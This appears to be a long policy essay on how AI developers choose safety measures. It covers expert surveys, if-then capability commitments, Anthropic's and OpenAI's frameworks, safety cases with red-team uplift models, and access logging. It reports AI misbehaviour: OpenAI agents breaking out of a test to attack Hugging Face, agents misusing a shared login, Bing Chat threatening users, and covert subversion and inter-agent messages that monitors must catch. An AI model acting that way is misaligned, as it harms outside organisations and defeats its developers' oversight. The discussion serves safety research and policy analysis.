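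On a five-point scale, the experts rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible. Each expert then picked the combination of ten measures they thought would reduce the risks most. Their instructions were to assume that the law required each measure, developers carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it.

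The table covers some of the more popular measures and gives the share of experts who agreed that each would work. Each range runs from the type of risk with the least agreement to the type with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Audits by third parties before deployment | 62–87% |
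| Protections for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

At least 91% of the experts considered every measure on the list technically feasible. Opinions on advanced information security were mixed. Many experts said staged deployment could reveal problems early, but others pointed out that criminals could wait for the full release and that some risks appear only at large scale. Access logging was not one of the 27 measures.

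The percentages show how many experts expect some worthwhile effect, but the break-even condition requires the size of that effect. Even if 80% of experts agree that a filter would reduce a risk, it might reduce it by only 2%. Uuk and colleagues also didn't ask the experts to weigh costs, and they warn that a high score is not necessarily an endorsement of the measure.

The assumption of good execution probably makes the scores too favourable. A developer that adopts a measure voluntarily has no regulator supervising it and may carry the measure out badly. The sample may also have made the scores too favourable. Only 7.9% of respondents, about six people, worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those contacted. People who already worried about AI risks may have been more willing to finish a long survey.

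Still, the survey is some evidence. If specialists in biological weapons had thought filters were pointless, a developer would have had a good reason to spend its money elsewhere. Their comments also describe specific ways measures might fail, which a developer can test for. Expert opinion can therefore help a developer decide which measures to try first, but it can't establish whether a measure that costs $2 million a year averts more than $2 million of harm. The experts could also all share the same mistake, since few of them can have seen the harms in question.

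Uuk and colleagues themselves call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. A developer that waits for this data may be relying on others to adopt the measures first and collect it.

### The reply from Casper and colleagues

Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence favours inaction, because the evidence that reaches policymakers is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

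Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research for years in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, and report that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't list company ties held by five of its 17 authors. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The article asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, which would hardly include an access log.

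The historical examples cited by advocates of early action are all cases in which the early warnings proved right: tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. By contrast, decades of research on the magnetic fields around power lines left the danger in doubt. A fair test of early action would have to include the false alarms as well.

Casper and colleagues' more useful argument rests on a distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these can produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including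 registration of advanced models, reports of serious incidents and documentation of security measures.

The original point about evidence concerns laws, but it also applies to voluntary measures such as access logs and staged releases. Two-person approval for access to model weights also concerns how a developer works, but it produces little evidence about theft. A developer therefore has to ask what it would learn from each measure.

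When adoption is the only way to learn, the set-up argument loses much of its force. With the same $2 million set-up cost, six months of use would cost $3 million. It would avert $5 million if the measure worked, and a working measure would then bring a further net gain of $8 million in the following year. Adoption is worthwhile when

5q + 8q > 3

so the chance of success has to be above only about 23%. The developer that gave its measure a 30% chance should now go ahead. For a filter that a red team can test beforehand, the 43% figure still applies, and the developer should wait for the results.

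The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor also only partly succeeds. Nobody has to estimate the probability of extinction before asking a company to report incidents. But Casper and colleagues call the burden of unnecessary registration "practically negligible" compared with the large-scale risks from AI, and a sceptic who thinks those risks are tiny would want to know what other benefits registration has. Incident reporting is easier to justify to this sceptic because it can help with everyday failures too.

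Casper and colleagues have a weaker answer to the concern about compounding costs. They say that their requirements would be far lighter than substantive ones, and that compliance may be trivial for developers that already plan to do similar things. That may be true of each requirement, but there are 15 of them, and Casper and colleagues don't estimate the total cost or consider how much staff time would go into producing documents instead of improving security.

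Casper and colleagues take false confidence more seriously. They want outsiders to be able to examine the documents, and courts to be able to compare a company's practices with its competitors', so that companies can't get away with empty paperwork. This works only if the outsiders are competent and the documents contain enough information to judge. It also depends on legal requirements, because companies have a reason not to collect such evidence voluntarily. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down possible defects, since an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. A developer's lawyers might object to an access log for the same reason, because it could show what the company knew about a theft and when.

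## The case for tying measures to capability thresholds

A developer can also prepare a safeguard and put it in place once it finds that its model is dangerous enough to need one, rather than waiting for proof that the safeguard works. The safeguard's effectiveness would still be uncertain. A developer that finds its model can help someone make a biological weapon learns that the harm is more likely, but not whether its filter would stop anyone.

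### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

The developer first names the capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer then says what it will do if a model has this ability. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. In practice,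 that probably means pausing work once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

Testing for the capability is difficult. Ideally, researchers would ask two groups of capable people without relevant training to make and release a real weapon, one group with a model's help and one without, but nobody can run that experiment. Volunteers can do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. A human expert can also act as a future model and advise volunteers by chat, which shows where advice helps most and supplies questions for quicker tests. In 2024 most tests were much simpler, such as asking the model questions about chemistry or biology.

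Answering such questions is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly, even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it, probably can't do the harder task. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous, and might only have memorised similar questions, so these cheap tests can't show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, applying the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

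### Karnofsky's argument

Safeguards tied to capability thresholds burden the developer and its users only when a model might need them. A filter against biological weapons on a model that has little capability in biology would block some legitimate questions and prevent almost no harm.

Karnofsky also thinks the rule could appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Suppose testing costs $1 million a year and the safeguards cost another $10 million a year once the model reaches the threshold. Someone who is sure that next year's model will reach it expects to pay $11 million that year. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% expects to pay $1.5 million. They would disagree about adopting the safeguards now, but both could support the rule.

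They would still have to agree on what counts as reaching the threshold. Karnofsky says that whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on which weapons it covers and how much risk they pose. For his example, he assumes a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

A threshold also gives the developer something to plan for. If the developer expects a dangerous model in three years, it can hire people and build safeguards before then. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Planning ahead partly answers the worry that a developer waiting for evidence will run out of time.

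The argument is weaker for an access log than for a filter. In the earlier example, the log cost $2 million a year but prevented $780,000 a year in losses to the company, even if the stolen model was harmless. Waiting three years for a threshold would therefore save about $3.7 million rather than $6 million. The developer would also have no record of normal access to help it recognise suspicious access later.

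### The evidence dilemma and gradual progress

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind respond to the evidence dilemma by preparing early for risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and leaving more speculative risks to future research. Their plan covers systems that are built with current training methods and match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves out new dangers from superintelligence. For misuse, they translate each capability threshold into a test score and decide when to start preparing based on forecasts of when a model will reach that score.

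Developers can safely put off addressing a risk only if they get some warning of it. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If developers went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem. The assumption still allows for fast progress, and Shah and colleagues think AI might speed up AI research so much that developers would have very little time to react.

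METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided some evidence on this in November 2026 after spending 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

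The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models show a broad acceleration, not the single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress that someone could see in the released models alone. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process of AI systems building better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details might help other developers go faster.

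On this evidence, the assumption of gradual progress still holds, though a steady average could hide a jump in one dangerous skill. But even if progress is smooth, safeguards take months to build. Suppose a developer expects to reach a threshold in 24 months and plans to spend the last 12 building a safeguard. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as expected, its models will reach the threshold in under 13 months, about 11 months before the safeguard is ready. Shah and colleagues try to limit this problem by favouring measures that developers can quickly add to existing systems.

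### Safeguards applied as a precaution

Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy around if-then commitments and grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added filters and stronger security against sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

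Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3, but warned that its next models might. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, without having determined that the model required them. Anthropic said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, and that starting early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company argued that the danger from weapons at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That may be right, but a company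 that sets both the threshold and the required measures in an if-then commitment can always weaken the measures just before it has to comply.

OpenAI also applied safeguards before it was sure they were necessary. In July 2025, it took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology. It did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Under the OpenAI framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, the company could not deploy a model at that level until safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium".

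In these cases, the company's inability to rule out the capability triggered the measures. Karnofsky's buffer allows for this, which is likely when tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy and reviewed how the earlier versions had worked. Anthropic (2026) said that the policy had pushed it to build better filters and that it had applied ASL-3 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

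But the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

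This was a bigger problem for Anthropic's public aims than for its own safeguards. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. If it wasn't sure that a model had crossed one, it had little evidence to show them. It also found the political climate hostile to regulation, and feared that no company acting alone could meet the requirements for more dangerous models.

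Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it would grade itself. The policy no longer lists specific controls for future capability levels, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid.

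Anthropic's pledge to pause changed the most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

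Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is as advanced as Anthropic. Anthropic reasons that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.1, released in April, clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He credits the company with admitting the change in advance. He also reports that Karnofsky advocated the new approach and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

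Vague commitments are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing. These scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

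### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026, and two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models reach the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years' worth of progress in one year. For this second test, it must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, two years' worth would be equivalent to about 81 times as much (9 × 9). Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

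Even experts with access to private data had trouble applying the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

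The difference was tiny. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document dated one day earlier said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about that too. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

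Forecasts are useful here because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had missed such an acceleration before. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, especially when the company keeps part of the evidence secret.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Another measure is an internal method of finding jailbreaks that outperforms all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished the method on 6 October, five weeks before the filing and almost three months ahead of its target date. This is how an if-then commitment should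 work, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

### Is an ambiguous threshold just precaution?

A capability threshold affects when a developer starts applying safeguards, even if the developer applies them whenever it can't rule out danger. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 without ASL-3 safeguards, whereas a developer that adopted every promising measure at once would have applied them to that model too. A critic could say that a developer that acts whenever it can't rule out danger has gone back to adopting precautions without evidence, and this is partly true.

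Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year, the dangerous capability will arrive in six years, and tests will become inconclusive in four. Over ten years, adopting the safeguard immediately costs $100 million. Adopting it when the capability arrives costs $40 million, but the developer would need a perfect test to know when that happens. Adopting it when the tests become inconclusive costs $60 million, which is $20 million more than with a perfect test but still achieves two-thirds of the possible saving.

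Ambiguous test results do more damage to the agreement between people who disagree about the risk. The sceptic in the earlier example expected to pay $1.5 million, because the chance of a dangerous model was only 5%. If inconclusive tests are enough to trigger the safeguards, and there is a 50% chance of getting them, the expected cost rises to $6 million. The sceptic agreed to pay for safeguards against a dangerous model, but may have to pay for them because the tests are poor.

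Safeguards adopted this way are also hard to remove, because the developer would need to show that the model is safe without them, and the tests can't show that. Anthropic had kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4, but by version 3.4 it had promised to maintain or improve them.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that the policy still got safeguards built in time. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and applied ASL-3 about 20 months later. If it had started building only when its tests became inconclusive, Claude Opus 4 would probably have had to wait or launch without the new protections. But the evidence that the policy caused this work is mostly Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built the filters anyway. It is also unclear whether they were in time, because nobody knows when, or whether, its models became dangerous.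 An installed safeguard may also not work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed earlier.

A harder objection concerns expensive safeguards. Anthropic could act on an ambiguous result in 2025 because ASL-3 was affordable. Pausing development would cost far more, and a company under pressure from competitors could use the same ambiguity as a reason to continue. As thezvi notes, other critics have argued that a developer that doesn't trust its own measurements can't rely on them to trigger a pause. Thresholds are therefore most dependable for cheap safeguards, but delaying those safeguards also saves a developer the least.

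## The case for judging measures by whether they are enough

A developer can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but those safeguards may still leave too much risk. Some people would therefore ask the developer to show that its safeguards together make the risk acceptable, whatever they cost, and not to train or release the model if it can't show this.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities and has since left the company. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that leading AI companies "need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. Adopting every precaution costing less than a million dollars would not be enough to get a nuclear plant licensed.

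### How a safety case works

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers in other dangerous industries have used safety cases to argue that their measures are enough. In a safety case, the developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that people can check, gives evidence for each and admits what the evidence doesn't cover. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

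*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, called T.

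The developer supports this with three claims: the assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices along one route, the safeguards keep the risk from that route below T, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The argument fails if a well-funded group could also use the assistant to do great damage, however good the filters are.

The imaginary developer uses several safeguards, none of which has to be enough on its own. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, filters inputs and outputs, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report jailbreaks. It retrains the model and the filters every day on newly found jailbreaks.

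A red team then tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen as representative, and the developer records how long this takes. The red team must be more skilled than the average novice and have at least as many resources, and the developer pays it well for succeeding. Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer lets a banned tester continue but adds the time a real user would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

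### From red-team results to risk

Suppose the red team finds that the safeguards make novices spend three times as long. To find out whether that is enough, Clymer and colleagues use an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what people would do without it. If there are *a* attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected yearly damage is

a × D × (average chance of success)

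The chance of success rises with the time someone spends, and people differ in how long they will keep trying. Suppose a novice can make Q useful requests a day with an unguarded assistant, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to get equally far:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given number of days. The uplift is the expected damage with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected damage with no assistant.

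In an invented example, 100 novices a year make an attempt. Half give up after two months and the other half after six. The safeguards triple the time needed, so six months of work gets a novice only as far as two months would with an unguarded assistant, and two months only as far as about three weeks would, which is too short to succeed.

| Assistant | Chance of success after two months | Chance of success after six months | Expected successes a year |
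|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 2.5 |
| With safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |

If each success does $100 million of damage, the safeguards avert $200 million a year. They cost $5 million, so they pass the break-even test by a factor of forty. But the safeguarded assistant still adds $45 million of expected damage a year. If T is $10 million, the safeguards aren't enough and the developer shouldn't release the model.

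The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Once the added damage is below $10 million, the developer has made its case and needn't spend $1 million on another measure that would avert $3 million in damage, though it would do so under the break-even condition. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers would in practice keep reducing the risk even below T, especially where that is easy, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

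The uplift model rests on six assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false. They assume that:

- nobody succeeds in less than two weeks;
- the number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly;
- each attempt is independent of the others;
- the assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes;
- safeguards slow novices down but don't change what they ask or in what order;
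- novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The second fails if a helpful assistant leads more people to try, and the third fails if one attacker copies another. Clymer and colleagues think a developer can deal with such errors by choosing figures that overstate the risk.

Safeguards can also get worse after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request. The risk took three months to pass the threshold T, because novices need months to finish an attempt. A developer that promised to fix such problems within one month, by restricting access if necessary, would therefore act in time. The method doesn't suit harms that someone could cause within days of finding a jailbreak.

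Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgement about whether the harmful requests are representative, how many people will make an attempt and whether the six assumptions are cautious enough. A safety case doesn't remove these guesses, but it makes them easier to find and challenge because a critic can point to the exact claim that seems wrong.

Overstating every guess causes a different problem. Suppose the damage an assistant adds is really $1 million a year, and the developer calculates it by multiplying five numbers. If it doubles each one to be safe, it gets $32 million and concludes that an acceptable product does more than three times the damage the limit allows. A developer that has seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily, and they leave it to future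 work to make evaluations reliable without such large margins.

### OpenAI's safety cases

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI already judges safeguards by whether they are enough. It doesn't release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for "Critical" capabilities the same standard also applies during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

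In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on some of its *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. A company that accepted only low-cost measures would probably not have taken these steps.

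On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

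*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's review of a training run's safety case is meant to work. Someone from another team looks for holes in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must begin its plan for pausing every affected run.

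A single veto is stricter than advice that leaders can reject, although everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines were also narrow, covering reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list that would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doesn't think following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of known problems. That worry applies to safety cases as much as to break-even calculations. He also wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

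OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extended the approach to a model's whole life. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before outsiders get access. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During research, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's training and on limits built into the product.

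OpenAI said that these requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence. It had also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its standards. Still, two reviewers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether OpenAI had met the standard, because "sufficient" isn't a number like T.

Outsiders will check part of the argument. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims about *subversion*, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

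- training didn't reward subversion;
- demanding tests don't bring it out;
- models haven't attempted it in use inside OpenAI;
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

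### Too little or wasted

Tom McClelland (2026) gives a philosophical version of the complaint about low-cost precautions in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. He argues that if an AI system can suffer, it may deserve much more than such precautions, and if it can't, even these waste resources that could have helped beings that can. McClelland grants that low-cost precautions may soften this dilemma. His main objection is that nobody can estimate the probability that a system is sentient well enough to decide which systems need them.

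Partial protection is worth having, though someone could object to an access log in the same way, by saying that it won't stop thieves who are after the weights and wastes money if there are none. A $2 million log that averts 20% of a $20 million expected loss reduces that loss by $4 million, so the developer is $2 million better off in expectation, even though the remaining $16 million may be far too much. If no thief comes, the log was still a reasonable precaution.

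McClelland's objection about probabilities is also weaker here. He thinks consciousness resists scientific study, so he doesn't expect estimates of its probability to improve much. A red team can measure how long a filter withstands attacks, though the number of attackers remains a guess.

Poor estimates weaken the sufficiency test more than they weaken the case for cheap measures. Suppose a developer can estimate only that its assistant adds between $3 million and $300 million of expected damage a year. If the limit is $10 million, the developer can't tell whether its safeguards are enough. But a further measure that costs $1 million and halves the damage would avert between $1.5 million and $150 million, so the developer should adopt it anyway.

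The dilemma does carry over where protection is all or nothing. Suppose there are two routes to a model's weights, and a thief who finds one closed will use the other. Closing either route alone averts nothing, but closing both, at $2 million each, averts 80% of the $20 million expected loss, or $16 million. A developer would therefore adopt both measures if it considered them together, but reject both if it judged them separately. If the second route cost $50 million to close, closing only the first would be both inadequate and a waste of money, even though theft is a real danger. Many thieves are less persistent, so closing the easy route would usually stop some of them.

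### When only cheap measures have a chance

A safety case is useful only if the developer is willing to act on it. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines an unwilling developer. Ten of its employees worry about catastrophe, but the company as a whole mostly doesn't. The ten can adopt safety measures only as long as it is easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

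The ten employees have to keep their measures cheap, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing budget. The measures also have to be very easy for other staff to comply with, because the company will withdraw anything that makes someone else's work harder. The ten can use complicated methods if they handle all the complications themselves.

An access log could meet both conditions, since software writes the entries and the ten could read them. A rule requiring two people to approve each use of the weights would probably fail, because every researcher who needed the weights would have to find a colleague first. Much of what OpenAI adopted in 2026 would probably fail too. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitored. If that activity took up 15% of the company's computing, monitoring alone would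 use the whole 3%.

Readers of Shlegeris's post doubted that the ten could do even this much. One commented that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. The same reader thought checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact would be manageable, though it would still disrupt some people's work. This reader also expected the group to get between 0.3% and 1% of the computing, which might still be enough for useful work. Another reader pointed out that a company might stop information from passing between teams, in which case the ten would have to ask each team to do its own audits.

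A measure can also fail because of a deadline. The New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep the releases on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. The reporters saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously. The monitoring they wanted may not have been cheap, but a company in such a hurry might also refuse a measure that cost almost nothing and took a week to install.

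Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about relying on a few insiders using low-cost techniques. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still thinks such insiders could reduce the risk considerably, but he now puts more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety.

Shlegeris also doubts that a legal limit on risk would work as its supporters hope. If regulators required companies to show that their risk was below some level, he would expect the companies' risk assessments to be wrong. A company under outside pressure tries to satisfy the people applying it, which may not make its systems safer. He therefore suggests choosing what to ask for partly by how easily outsiders can verify it. An access log is easier to verify than a safety case, because an auditor can check in a day whether the log is running but might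 need months to judge whether all the safeguards together are enough.

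## What access logging and security hardening have caught and missed

Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about how well the measures work. In the running example, a $2 million access log is worth building if it averts more than 10% of the expected loss from theft. Guesses might range from 50%, if staff are expected to read the log and act on it, to 1%, if the entries are expected to go unread. RAND's count of one or two leaked models doesn't show which guess is closer. In the summer of 2026, however, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI published a long account of which controls had failed and how its staff had handled the warnings.

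### What a useful log records

A useful log entry records which person or program acted, what it did, when and from where, and whether the system allowed it. For model weights, the entry should also record the reason for access and who approved it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system that collects this information. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, states a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An investigator can compare what the employee did with the stated reason, and any access outside an approved period is easy to spot.

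Access logs are much less useful when many users share one account. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company had given many of its AI agents the same login for an internal server that supplied software packages. In a log organised by account, everything those agents did on the server would have appeared under a single user. In July 2026, after agents had misused the shared login, OpenAI stopped giving it to new research work.

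Developers can also record an agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. An ordinary log might show that an agent saved a file in an odd place, and the chain of thought might reveal that the file was a message to another agent. That text may be incomplete or misleading, so an investigator needs both records.

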